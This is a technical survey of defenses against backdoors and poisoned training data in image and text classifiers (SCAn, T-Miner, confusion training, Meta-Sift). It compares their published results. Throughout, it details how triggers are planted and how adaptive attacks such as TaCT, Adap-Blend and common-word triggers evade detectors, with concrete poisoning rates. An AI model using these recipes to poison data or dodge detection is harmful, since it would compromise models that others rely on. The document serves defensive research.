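# Backdoor detection and poisoned-sample defenses at USENIX Security, 2021 to 2023

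## Backdoors, poisoned training data and what a defender can inspect

A backdoor, or trojan, is behavior that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. On other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Attackers usually plant backdoors through the training data. A classifier, which sorts images, texts or files into a fixed set of classes, learns from labeled examples. The people who train it often scrape those examples from the web, buy them from vendors or crowdsource them. Anyone who controls a small part of that supply can add examples that teach the model to respond to the trigger.

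Four of the defenses presented at USENIX Security, a yearly academic conference on computer security, between 2021 and 2023 make quite different assumptions about what the defender has to work with. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang et al., 2019) introduced SCAn, which looks for contaminated classes in a model's internal representations. *T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid et al., 2021) presented a tool that recovers trigger words from a text classifier. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) introduced confusion training, which uses a small clean set to expose poisoned examples. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan et al., 2022) addressed how to obtain such a clean set. The years in parentheses are those of the first public drafts; SCAn and T-Miner were presented at the conference in 2021 and the other two in 2023.

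### Planting a backdoor

The standard image example is a stop sign with a sticker on it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used 8,612 images of US traffic signs and a network that sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied stop-sign images, pasted a patch the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, changed its label to "speed limit" and trained the network on both the original images and the altered copies. They tried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as the patch, and the trained networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of patched stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the patch. They then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labeled a photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

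In text, the trigger is a word or short phrase. Azizi and colleagues describe a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It rates a review of a film "devoid of merit" as negative with 91% confidence, but when the word "screenplay" is inserted before "merit", it rates the review as positive with 95% confidence. To plant this backdoor, the attacker picks a trigger phrase, inserts it at a random position in some of the training texts and gives those texts the wrong label. The classifier then learns to associate the phrase with that label during training.

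An ordinary accuracy test misses a backdoor because the test set is a held-back sample of normal inputs, none of which carries the trigger. The test therefore measures only the behavior that the attacker took care to preserve. The traffic-sign networks with backdoors scored between 87.1% and 90.2% on clean signs, against 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes. With 250 altered images in the training set, the models misclassified about 90% of triggered test images as the attacker wished, and still reached 92–93% accuracy on the normal test set, the same as a model trained on clean data. The defender can't simply test for the trigger either, since it may have any shape, size and position, and only the attacker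 knows it.

### The attacker's powers and the terms of measurement

The threat model for data poisoning defines what the attacker can do. In the version that Qi and colleagues use, the attacker can alter up to half of the training set and knows the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the defenses that the victim might apply, but does not control the training run or where the model is later used. Tang and colleagues make similar assumptions, but their attacker also cannot see the model's parameters or the data that others contribute. Gu and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, a contractor who trains the model for a customer and can change anything in the process. Azizi and colleagues allow for both cases. Test results for an attack that needs control of training are therefore weak evidence of how well a defense works against poisoned data alone.

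A poisoned sample is a training example the attacker has altered to plant the backdoor, and the poison rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned. The target class is the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive ("speed limit" in the sign example). In the attacks above, the poisoned samples carry a wrong label, which a careful human checker could notice. In a clean-label attack, the label still looks right and only the image has changed, sometimes too slightly to see.

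Two probabilities describe how well an attack works. Write *F*(*x*) for the class that the model assigns to an input *x*, *y* for the true class, *T*(*x*) for the same input with the trigger added, and *t* for the target class. Then

clean accuracy = P( *F*(*x*) = *y* )

attack success rate = P( *F*(*T*(*x*)) = *t*, given that *y* ≠ *t* )

The attacker wants accuracy on clean inputs to stay close to that of an honestly trained model and the attack success rate to be high; Azizi and colleagues set the threshold for that rate at 90%. Some backdoors are source-specific, meaning the trigger works only on inputs from certain original classes, and the attack success rate then counts only those inputs. To make a backdoor source-specific, the attacker can add cover samples, which are training examples that carry the trigger but keep their correct label. These samples weaken the link between the trigger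 and the target class.

Several defenses examine a network's internal computations. A neural network computes its answer in layers, and an input's representation is the vector computed in the last hidden layer, just before the final classification. In a model with a backdoor, the representations of poisoned and clean samples of the target class often form separate groups, which is called latent separation. A plausible cause is that the model gives these samples the same label for different reasons, as with a stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign. But the separation isn't guaranteed, and an attacker can try to prevent it.

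For a defense that flags training samples, the true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples it flags. In a set of 50,000 images of which 150 are poisoned (a poison rate of 0.3%), a defense with a true positive rate of 95% catches 142 or 143 of the poisoned images and misses seven or eight. If its false positive rate is 2%, it also removes 997 of the 49,850 clean images. It therefore flags about 1,140 images, of which only one in eight is poisoned. This does little harm to someone who just wants to train a model, because 98% of the clean data remains, but it would be a bad basis for accusing a data supplier. Whether the seven or eight missed images can still plant the backdoor depends on the attack, so Qi and colleagues also retrain a model on the cleaned data and measure the attack success rate.

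### Four tasks

"Backdoor detection" refers to several tasks that require different evidence. Someone who has downloaded a trained model may only want to know whether it contains a backdoor, so they can reject it if it does. This can be done without the training data, but it does not identify any poisoned data. A more specific task is to find the contaminated class, meaning the label that the attacker targeted. In a dataset like CIFAR-10, this still leaves about 5,000 suspect images, most of them clean. The most specific task is to classify each training sample as poisoned or clean, and the two rates above measure how well a method does this.

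Selecting a subset that is certainly clean places different demands on a defender than detecting poisoned samples does. The defender can ignore nearly all of the clean data, since a set smaller than 1% of the whole is often enough to support other defenses, but the selection must contain no poisoned samples. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that learns from 100 trusted images. It caught 99.95% of poisoned samples when all 100 were clean, and 3.11% when a single one was poisoned. A defender who drew 100 images at random from the example set above would include at least one poisoned image about 26% of the time. Removing everything that the 95% detector flags before drawing would reduce that risk considerably, but the seven or eight poisoned images it missed would remain in the pool.

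| Defense | Task | Access to training data | Access to the model | Clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | Find contaminated classes | Full | Full, including representations; no part in its training | Yes; the authors tried sizes from 10% down to 1% of the training set |
| T-Miner | Judge a whole text classifier | None | Full, including weights and vocabulary | No; it generates nonsense text instead |
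| Confusion training | Flag single training samples | Full | The defender trains models on the data | Yes; 250 to 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, labels not needed |
| Meta-Sift | Select a clean subset | Full | The defender trains models on the data | No; producing one is its purpose |

The headline numbers of the four defenses are therefore not comparable. For example, T-Miner's accuracy is measured over models and confusion training's true positive rate over images. The categories also overlap a little. SCAn can also screen inputs to a running model, and Qi and colleagues scored it as a detector of single samples. Other defenses have different aims, such as removing a backdoor from a trained model or changing the training procedure so that poisoned data does not implant one.

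### The defenses that came before

All four papers respond to a few earlier methods, which often serve as baselines. Neural Cleanse, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, checks trained image models for backdoors. For each label, it computes the smallest patch that would make the model assign that label to all other inputs, and it flags the model if one label needs a far smaller patch than the rest. It requires the model and some correctly labeled clean samples. The search adjusts pixels in small continuous steps, so it does not carry over directly to text, where words cannot be changed gradually.

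Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures both rely on latent separation, meaning that poisoned and clean samples have distinguishable representations. Activation Clustering, introduced by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, splits the representations of each class into two clusters and treats a class as suspect if, for instance, one cluster is much smaller than the other. It requires no trusted data. Spectral Signatures, from Tran and colleagues, finds the direction in which the representations of a class vary most, scores each sample by its distance from the class average along that direction, and removes the highest-scoring samples. The method is still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process program code, where a poison rate of 1% was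 enough for a 100% attack success rate.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) screens incoming inputs after a model is deployed. It blends each input with several other images and checks how much the model's predictions vary. Predictions vary widely for a normal image, but an image with a strong trigger is still consistently classified as the target class.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defense

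Each of these methods relies on some regularity in backdoored models, such as a small trigger or a separate cluster. Once a method is public, an attacker can learn which regularity it relies on and design an attack without it, which is called an adaptive attack. Tests against older attacks show only that a defense works against attackers who don't know about it. Tang and colleagues concluded that Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Activation Clustering, among others, "fail to raise the bar" for an attacker who plants a source-specific backdoor.

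Most authors now include adaptive attacks of their own, and these are worth having, because the authors know best where their method is weak. They also have every reason to stop looking once the defense holds. STRIP shows the problem. Gao and colleagues reported that it withstood an adaptive attack aimed at its measure of how scattered the predictions are. A year later *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) pointed out that this attack had left triggered inputs with abnormally scattered predictions, which made them conspicuous in a new way. Its authors retrained a model so that triggered and clean inputs scattered to the same degree, and STRIP's threshold no longer separated them. (This attacker controls the model's weights, so the result bears less directly on poisoned data.)

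Spectral Signatures also performed poorly when other researchers tested it. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) ran it against a clean-label attack that placed 100 poisoned images among 800. For most pairs of source and target class, none of the 135 images the defense flagged was poisoned, even though the testers had specified which class to examine. Qi and colleagues later ran STRIP, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering on CIFAR-10. All three detected every poisoned image in Gu and colleagues' sticker attack. Against Adap-Patch, an attack designed to suppress the separation between poisoned and clean images in latent space, they detected 0.5%, 1.1% and none of the poisoned images, respectively.

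Outside testers also have interests. Researchers who publish a new attack want it to succeed, and those who publish a new defense want the existing defenses they compare it with to look weak, so they may not tune them as carefully as their inventors would. Still, a failure that outsiders demonstrate is stronger evidence than a success that the inventors report, because one working attack shows that a defense can fail, provided the attack stays within the defense's threat model.

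In *ASSET*, also presented at USENIX Security, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compared confusion training and other defenses with a new detector. The detector trains a model toward low loss (prediction error) on clean samples and high loss on suspect data, so that poisoned samples stand out by their loss. Pan and Zeng also led the work on Meta-Sift. *ASSET* states that confusion training needs at least 2,000 labeled clean samples, but Qi and colleagues describe using as few as 250, with labels supplied by the backdoored model itself.

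*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) was motivated by the repeated failure of defenses. Its method traces a misclassification back to the training data responsible, discarding groups of samples that did not cause the error until only the poisoned ones remain. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data.

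## Finding contaminated classes from a model's internal representations: Demon in the Variant

Tang and colleagues present an attack as well as a defense, SCAn, and the attack explains the defense's design. They began with an ordinary backdoor in a classifier for GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They took 200 images, about 0.5% of the training set, from a single class, pasted a small box onto each and gave them the target label. The trained model assigned to the target class 99.6% of triggered images from that class, 54.6% of triggered images across all classes, and 98.7% of triggered random images that belonged to no class. The network had evidently learned the trigger as a separate feature that mostly overrides the rest of the image. Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Activation Clustering all depend on the trigger dominating in this way.

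### A trigger that works on one class

The targeted contamination attack (TaCT) removes the trigger's dominance by making the backdoor source-specific. The attacker takes the poisoned samples from one source class and adds cover samples from a few other classes. To fit both sets, the network has to combine the trigger with features of the source class. Tang and colleagues imagine a face-recognition system that misidentifies a dishonest administrator as the chief executive but recognizes everyone else correctly, with or without the trigger.

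The attack needs few cover images. With attack images at 2% of the GTSRB training set and cover images at 0.1%, the model misclassified 97.0% of triggered images from the source class and 12.1% of those from other classes. Raising the cover images to 1% reduced the rate for other classes to 4.7%, and accuracy on clean signs stayed near 96%. The target class's poisoned and clean representations now overlapped when plotted along the two directions in which the class varies most.

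To test Neural Cleanse, Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 traffic-sign models with TaCT backdoors, using each of the 43 classes as the target with 32 combinations of trigger and position. Each training set contained 800 attack images and 400 cover images. Neural Cleanse flagged 3,185 classes across all the models, but only 89 of them (2.8%) were real targets. It caught 6.5% of the targets and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean classes, so it did little better than chance. STRIP also failed, even when the researchers helped it by blending each input only with images from the source class. When set to catch 95% of triggered images, it also flagged 54.2% of the clean ones.

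### Splitting each class in two

SCAn, the statistical contamination analyzer, compares each class with all the others instead of examining it alone. It treats a representation *r* as the sum of two parts:

*r* = μ + ε

Here μ is the identity, a vector common to all samples of a class, and ε is the variation, which differs from sample to sample. In face recognition, μ would represent the person and ε the pose, expression and lighting. The central assumption is that ε has the same distribution in every class. For example, different people smile in much the same way. A defender can therefore learn normal variation from some classes and apply it to the rest. A contaminated class contains both clean and poisoned samples under one label, so it should have two identities, μ₁ for the clean samples and μ₂ for the poisoned ones.

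The defender first runs the clean set through the model and estimates S, the covariance matrix of the variation, which describes how far representations spread in each direction and how the directions vary together. Because only the sum of μ and ε is observable, SCAn uses expectation-maximization. It computes the most likely identities and variations from provisional covariances, recomputes the covariances from those results, and repeats both steps until the values settle.

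SCAn then divides each class of the training set into two groups. It starts from a random division, estimates the two identities, and moves each sample to the group that fits it better, measuring distance relative to S. It repeats this until the groups stop changing. A likelihood-ratio statistic then measures how much better two groups fit the class than one:

J = Σ [ (*r* − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(*r* − μ) − (*r* − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(*r* − μⱼ) ]

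The sum runs over all samples in the class, μ is the identity of the whole class, and μⱼ is the identity of the group that contains the sample. Each term is the drop in the sample's squared distance from the center when μⱼ replaces μ as the center.

J is never a clean yes or no, because two centers always fit at least somewhat better than one. SCAn therefore looks for outliers among the classes. After rescaling J for the number of free parameters, it computes

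J* = | J − median of all classes | / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the classes' scores from their own median. For normally distributed scores, the denominator approximates one standard deviation, but a single extreme class barely affects it. SCAn flags a class as contaminated if J* exceeds e², about 7.39.

A made-up one-dimensional example, not taken from the paper, shows how J behaves. Suppose a class has 100 samples with unit variance, ten of which are poisoned and shifted by 4. For two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ samples whose means are a distance D apart, J is (*n*₁*n*₂/*n*) × D². Separating the poisoned samples from the clean ones gives 10 × 90 / 100 × 16 = 144. Splitting a clean class at its middle gives two means about 1.6 apart, so J is about 64. Across clean classes of this size, J averages about 64 with a standard deviation of about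 10, so the contaminated class is about eight standard deviations above the average, just past the threshold.

With a single poisoned sample, separating it from the other 99 gives a J of only 16. Splitting the class through the middle gives a higher J of about 69, which is barely above 64 and well within the normal scatter. A few poisoned samples are therefore hard to detect even when each lies far from the clean ones.

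The assumption that classes share the same kinds of variation is more plausible for faces and traffic signs than for CIFAR-10, where airplanes and frogs vary in largely different ways. A high J also does not necessarily mean that there is a trigger. In a large set of face photographs, Tang and colleagues found that classes with both baby and adult pictures of the same person scored higher than other clean classes, though still well below the contaminated ones.

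### The inventors' own tests

When thresholds were set so that each method caught 95% of the target classes in TaCT attacks on the traffic signs, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean classes, compared with 95.3% for Neural Cleanse and 77.5% for Activation Clustering. On CIFAR-10, with 320 models, the figures were 0%, 92.5% and 21.1%. Both older methods did much better against ordinary backdoors, where Activation Clustering matched SCAn's 0% on both datasets, so SCAn's advantage is almost entirely against source-specific attacks. "Demon in the Variant" estimates that SCAn, when screening inputs one at a time, needs about 50 triggered images before it detects further ones reliably.

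These comparisons used 1,000 clean images. In a separate test on TaCT, a clean set of 0.3% of the data was enough to make the target class stand out, and SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the images in the supposedly clean set were poisoned. This tolerance matters because a defender can rarely be certain that a clean set contains no poisoned images.

Tang and colleagues then attacked SCAn in three ways. In one, the attacker plants many backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target class, so many classes score high and none is an outlier. With a clean set of 1%, SCAn began to miss contaminated classes at eight triggers. With a clean set of 18%, it still worked with 21 target classes out of 43, but once more than half of the classes are contaminated, the median comes from a contaminated class. However, attacking more than half of the classes in ImageNet, a collection of photographs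 in 1,000 classes, reduced the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%.

An attacker could also try to infer S and design a trigger around it. Demon in the Variant tests this by comparing the covariance matrices of 100 models, trained on the same data with the same settings but different random starting values. The difference between two matrices was typically about as large as the matrices themselves, so an attacker who trains a substitute model gets a very poor estimate of S. But an attacker who wants a low J doesn't necessarily need to know the victim's S. Two networks can arrange the same information along different axes, which changes S but not J, because J measures distances relative to S.

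The last test was a direct search. Starting from a random trigger, the authors ran TaCT, trained a model, computed J* for the target class, estimated how small changes to the trigger would affect J*, and adjusted the trigger to lower it. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on two GPUs, J* had not fallen meaningfully. But the size of the trigger had hardly changed either, so the search may have been too weak. It also varied only the trigger's pixels and kept fixed the number of poisoned samples, their labels and the use of a single trigger for all of them. Changing these turned out to be a more effective way to attack.

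### Scattering the poisoned samples

SCAn tolerates more overlap between poisoned and clean samples than Activation Clustering does, but it still relies on latent separation. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tried to suppress that separation by poisoning the training data alone.

They worked from two explanations of why it arises. The network may learn a signal for the trigger that is strong enough to outweigh everything else in the image, or it may learn a shortcut that ignores the image's content. Cover samples counteract both. The attacker puts triggers on images from all classes, relabels a random part of them to the target class, and keeps the correct labels on the rest, which are the cover samples. A network that gave the trigger a dominant signal would get the cover samples wrong. No simple rule about the trigger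 fits all the labels either, so the network must also use the images' content. TaCT's cover samples, by contrast, follow a simple rule, since the label depends on the source class.

Cover samples also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses faint or partial triggers in the training data and the full trigger at test time. The full trigger is strong enough to overcome the training on cover samples. The partial triggers differ between poisoned samples, which scatters the samples' representations.

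Adap-Blend applies the idea to a trigger that covers the whole image. During poisoning, the attacker cuts a picture into 16 pieces and blends a random half of them into each sample at 15% opacity. At test time, the attacker blends in the whole picture at 20% opacity. On CIFAR-10, the attack used 150 poisoned samples and 150 cover samples. Adap-Patch uses four small patches. Each training image gets one partly transparent patch, and each test image gets two at full strength. This attack used 150 poisoned samples and 300 cover samples.

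In models trained on this data, the attack success rates were 76.5% for Adap-Blend and 97.5% for Adap-Patch. SCAn removed none of the poisoned samples of either attack, even when Qi and colleagues repeated the test with two other network architectures. On traffic signs, it removed 35.6% of Adap-Patch's poisoned samples and none of Adap-Blend's.

Two of their control experiments help explain these zeros. When they used Adap-Patch's four patches without the cover samples, SCAn removed 92.0% of the poisoned images, so the patch attack needed the cover samples to evade SCAn. In the other control, they used the ordinary blending attack, which has neither cover samples nor partial triggers. SCAn removed 0% of the poisoned samples when there were 150 and 94.7% when there were 300, so its failure against Adap-Blend is partly due to the small number of poisoned samples. Results from SPECTRE, a 2021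 detector that applies robust statistics to the representations, are better evidence that the adaptive design works, because SPECTRE caught 96.4% of the ordinary blending samples but only 6.9% of Adap-Blend's.

Detectors began to find the attacks again when 1,000 samples were poisoned. The attacks made poisoned and clean representations hard to tell apart without labels, but some difference remained when Qi and colleagues used the true labels to fit the best plane dividing the two groups.

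### What changes at low poison rates

Qi and colleagues tested SCAn again in their benchmark for confusion training, setting each attack's poison rate to about the lowest that still produced a working backdoor. SCAn caught none of the poisoned samples from Adap-Blend or Adap-Patch on either CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. It caught all of the poisoned samples from TaCT, the attack it was built to detect, on GTSRB but none on CIFAR-10. Against the other eight attacks on CIFAR-10, it caught between 87.7% and 100% of poisoned samples and discarded at most 1.9% of clean ones.

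The TaCT results look odd beside those in the separability paper, which are exactly the other way round:

| Test of SCAn against TaCT | Dataset | Attack images | Cover images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | GTSRB | 2% | 1% | 95% of target classes caught, 0.15% of clean classes flagged |
| Tang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 3% | 95% of target classes caught, no clean classes flagged |
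| Qi and colleagues, separability paper | GTSRB | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% of poisoned images caught |
| Qi and colleagues, separability paper | CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 100% of poisoned images caught |
| Qi and colleagues, benchmark | GTSRB | 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% of poisoned images caught |
| Qi and colleagues, benchmark | CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% of poisoned images caught |

The dataset alone can't explain this pattern. On GTSRB, the benchmark used a higher poison rate, which may have been enough to lift the target class over the threshold. On CIFAR-10, the poison rates were the same, but the separability paper used ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 parameters, and the benchmark used ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million. The separability paper also trained models with and without data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images) and reported whichever result was better for the defense.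 SCAn apparently depends, near its limit of detection, on training details that an attacker doesn't control and a defender has no reason to consider.

In both papers, Qi and colleagues flagged classes with scores above e, about 2.72. This is more lenient than the e² that Tang and colleagues recommend, so a stricter threshold is not to blame.

The most obvious difference between the benchmark and the original tests is the number of poisoned samples. Tang and colleagues added 1,000 attack images to a CIFAR-10 target class of 5,000, so one sample in six was poisoned. The benchmark used 150, or about one in 34. In the one-dimensional example, 1,000 poisoned samples need to lie 2.1 standard deviations from the clean ones before the correct split scores higher than a cut through the middle of a clean class, and 150 need to lie 4.7 away. Real representations have many dimensions, so these numbers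 are only a rough guide to how much an attacker gains by using fewer samples. Using fewer barely weakens the attack, since at a 0.3% poisoning rate TaCT still succeeded on 99.6% of triggered images in the benchmark. After SCAn had cleaned the data and the model had been retrained, the attack success rate was 98.0%.

Evaluations from 2026 are mostly unfavorable to SCAn, but some are stronger evidence than others. *SCR* (2026), which proposes a new detector, tests TaCT on CIFAR-10 with 2% attack and 3% cover images, the rates that Tang and colleagues had used. Its results table has only a dash for SCAn in this test, and SCAn's average of 39.99% over all attacks suggests that dashes count as zero. That would mean SCAn fails even at its inventors' own poison rates, but the configuration in *SCR* may have put it at a disadvantage. The table also has dashes for two clean-label attacks at 1%, whereas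 in the benchmark SCAn caught at least 98% of the poisoned samples from attacks of the same kinds, one of them at a lower rate. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, *SCR* reports that SCAn caught 96.7% to 99.8% of the poisoned samples from three attacks at a 1% poison rate, with no false positives.

The result in *Checkerboard* (2026) is easier to interpret. This clean-label attack adds a faint pattern to images that already belong to the target class, so the poisoned samples share the class's real identity. SCAn's score for the target class was 0.48 on CIFAR-10 and 0.31 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, against a threshold of 7.39. Scores below 1 are typical of clean classes, so no reasonable threshold would have flagged the target class.

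## Recovering trigger words from a text classifier: T-Miner

Unlike SCAn, which needs the training data as well as the model, T-Miner is for defenders who have only the finished model, such as a company that downloaded a text classifier or paid a contractor to train one. Azizi and colleagues assume that the defender can inspect the whole model but has no training data or clean text. They also assume that the trigger is a fixed phrase of one to four words with a success rate above 90%.

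### Why words are harder to search than pixels

Neural Cleanse's gradual search over pixels doesn't work on text. A text classifier replaces each word with a vector from a table, called the word's embedding, and a vector halfway between two entries doesn't correspond to any word. Trying every phrase is also impractical, because the vocabulary in Azizi and colleagues' restaurant-review task has about 9,000 words, which makes roughly 730 billion three-word phrases.

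Adjusting the embedding directly and then looking for the nearest real word can fail to recover a trigger. In *PICCOLO*, Liu, Shen and colleagues give an example using a model with the trigger "immensity". The search found an embedding that changed the classifier's answer on all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", changed it on only 25% of them. Real words occupy a tiny part of the embedding space, and training does little to determine how a model behaves in the rest.

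### From random words to a verdict

T-Miner trains a generator network to rewrite texts so that the classifier moves them from a source class to a target class. Because words are discrete, the generator gives the classifier a probability for every word in the vocabulary during training, instead of a single chosen word. A small change in the generator's weights then produces a small change in the classifier's output.

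The training texts are strings of 15 random words. The generator consists of an encoder, which compresses a text into a vector, and a decoder, which writes a new text from that vector and the desired class. It first practices on 100,000 unlabeled strings and then trains on 5,000 that the suspect classifier has labeled, minimizing

L = R + 0.5 C + 0.03 D

R, the reconstruction loss, penalizes departures from the input, which keeps the edits small. C, the classification loss, is high when the classifier does not assign the rewritten text to the target class. D, the diversity loss, is the entropy of the edits across a batch of texts, which is low when the generator makes the same edits to every text. With R and C alone, the generator could find a different edit for each text instead of a trigger that works on all of them. Without D, T-Miner missed 16 of 50 backdoored models.

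T-Miner then feeds the trained generator 1,000 random texts from the source class and collects the words it adds. In one of these texts, the generator replaced "bernard" with "nail" and "whisky" with "suspense", two words of the trigger "nail biting suspense". Because the generator picks the most likely word at each position, one wrong choice can make the rest of the phrase wrong. Top-K search compensates by making variants of each phrase, replacing one word at a time with each of five likely alternatives.

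T-Miner then filters the candidate phrases by inserting each one into 200 random texts and keeping those that move at least 60% of the texts to the target class. Azizi and colleagues checked this threshold on real text, where phrases at the 60% mark changed the classifier's prediction in 52% to 97% of cases, depending on the task.

A phrase that passes the filter isn't necessarily a trigger. Clean text classifiers also have phrases that push almost any input into a given class, known as universal adversarial perturbations. To distinguish them from triggers, T-Miner creates 1,000 random phrases that the classifier assigns to the target class and compares their representations with those of the surviving candidates. It does this with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups points with enough close neighbors and leaves isolated points as outliers. Phrases that fool clean models usually fall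 inside a cluster, while planted triggers usually lie far from any cluster. T-Miner flags the model if it finds even one outlier. The method therefore also relies on a kind of latent separation, but between phrases rather than training samples.

T-Miner can detect a backdoor without recovering the whole trigger. In a restaurant-review model with the trigger "white stuffed meatballs", it found only "stuffed". But the generator combined that word with others into "goto stuffed wonderful", which moved 98% of the random texts to the target class and stood out as an outlier. Among the 180 models with triggers of two to four words, T-Miner recovered just one word in 125 and the full phrase in 18. Partial recovery is enough to reject a model, but it is less useful for blocking users whose queries contain the trigger, which Azizi and colleagues also suggest.

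### The main test

Azizi and colleagues trained 240 backdoored and 240 clean models on five tasks: restaurant reviews, film reviews, hate speech, news topics and fake news. The poison rate was 10%. T-Miner detected all 240 backdoored models and wrongly flagged three clean ones. Without Top-K search, it missed 25 backdoored models and wrongly flagged four clean ones.

The paper and its abstract on the conference website give T-Miner's overall accuracy as 98.75%, which is lower than the counts imply. Three errors in 480 models make an accuracy of 99.4%. The published figure equals 237 out of 240, the share of clean models that T-Miner passed, so the error is probably in the denominator.

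All three false alarms came from restaurant reviews, where T-Miner flagged phrases such as "delicious gem phenomenal". The word "delicious" appears in 20% of the positive reviews in the training data, so the classifier learned to associate it with praise, much as it would learn a planted trigger. T-Miner can detect that a phrase has an unusually strong effect, but not whether someone planted it deliberately.

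This weakness is more serious for classifiers that are easily fooled. In a separate test on spam filters, where even random changes to an email often change its classification, T-Miner flagged all 40 backdoored models but also 16 of 40 clean ones. Azizi and colleagues call this an "unexpected side-benefit" because it reveals that the clean models are fragile. That may help someone choose a spam filter, but a 40% false positive rate is far too high for deciding whether a supplier has tampered with one.

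The defender also doesn't know which class the attacker has targeted. This hardly matters with two classes, but a classifier with four has twelve pairs of source and target class to check, and each adds a chance of a false alarm. The news-topic tests appear to cover only the pairs that the attacks used.

### The inventors' adaptive attacks

Azizi and colleagues tried six ways to evade T-Miner, with these results when it used Top-K search:

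| Attack | Backdoored models | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter the trigger's three words through the text | 50 | 50 |
| Build the trigger from very common words | 150 | 125 |
| Train the model to keep triggers from becoming outliers | 30 | 30 |
| Plant ten triggers at once | 50 | 50 |
| Plant a weak backdoor that works less than 60% of the time | 150 | 134 |
| Make the backdoor source-specific | 40 | 40 |

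Scattering the trigger words, which was meant to leave T-Miner with fragments too weak to pass its filter, did not work. The generator found at least one trigger word in every model, and the resulting phrases passed the filter.

Building triggers from common words was the most effective way to evade T-Miner. These words already occur in texts of every class, so the classifier's output does little to push the generator toward them. But the attack required a poison rate of 25% and did not work with single-word triggers. The 125 detections also overstate T-Miner's success. In 63 of those models it recovered no trigger word and flagged some other phrase, so it detected at most 62 of the 150 models through the trigger itself. Azizi and colleagues propose running the most common words through the outlier test as well. This exposed the attack in the three tasks where T-Miner had missed models, and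 it raised no false alarms on 40 clean models. The defender would have to use similar public text to estimate which words are common.

In the third attack, the attacker controls training and adds a loss term that pulls the representations of trigger phrases toward those of ordinary phrases. The phrases used in training did move into the clusters of ordinary phrases, but T-Miner combined the trigger words with new ones, and those combinations were still outliers. Azizi and colleagues tried this attack only on film reviews. With ten triggers, the trigger phrases might have formed their own cluster and no longer counted as outliers, but this did not happen.

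The 16 weak backdoors that T-Miner missed were all in hate-speech classifiers, where it caught only 14 of 30. Azizi and colleagues see little cause for concern because weak backdoors succeed less often, but how much that limits the threat depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants to flood a platform with abusive posts may be content if half of them get through.

The source-specific models classified restaurant reviews as negative, neutral or positive, and the trigger worked only on negative reviews. Unlike Neural Cleanse, T-Miner searches for triggers that move inputs from one specific class to another, so a trigger limited to one source class is no harder to find. T-Miner also correctly identified all 40 clean models in this test as clean.

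### Larger models

The classifiers in these tests were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, and one small transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Liu and colleagues ran T-Miner on much larger transformers from TrojAI, a US government competition in detecting backdoored models. In the training set of the fifth round, T-Miner detected 105 of 828 backdoored models (12.7%) and wrongly flagged 26 of 670 clean ones.

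Some triggers in that round were whole sentences, which fall outside T-Miner's assumptions. But T-Miner did no better in the sixth round, where the triggers included single words such as "immensity". In 23 of 24 backdoored models, none of the trigger's words were among T-Miner's 100 most frequent candidates. The generator had failed, so the later steps had no trigger words to identify. Liu and colleagues argue that a generator can learn to produce triggers only if its training data covers the range of possible triggers, which is hard to achieve.

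PICCOLO, the researchers' own method, represents an unknown trigger word as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary and adjusts those probabilities directly. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger phrase. In 21 of the same 24 models, a real trigger word ranked among its top 20.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, use a similar relaxation. Each position in the trigger is a weighted mixture of all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the vocabulary, with weights

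αⱼ = exp(*w*ⱼ/λ) / Σₖ exp(*w*ₖ/λ)

The search adjusts the values *w*, and λ is a temperature. At a high temperature, the search runs smoothly but may settle on a mixture that corresponds to no token. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on a single token, but the search easily gets stuck. The method therefore lowers the temperature while the candidate trigger works well, and raises it and adds random noise when progress stops. The method correctly classified 95.4% of the models in the sixth-round test set, taking about 200 seconds per model. T-Miner's accuracy was 52%, close to guessing, and it took about 51 minutes per model.

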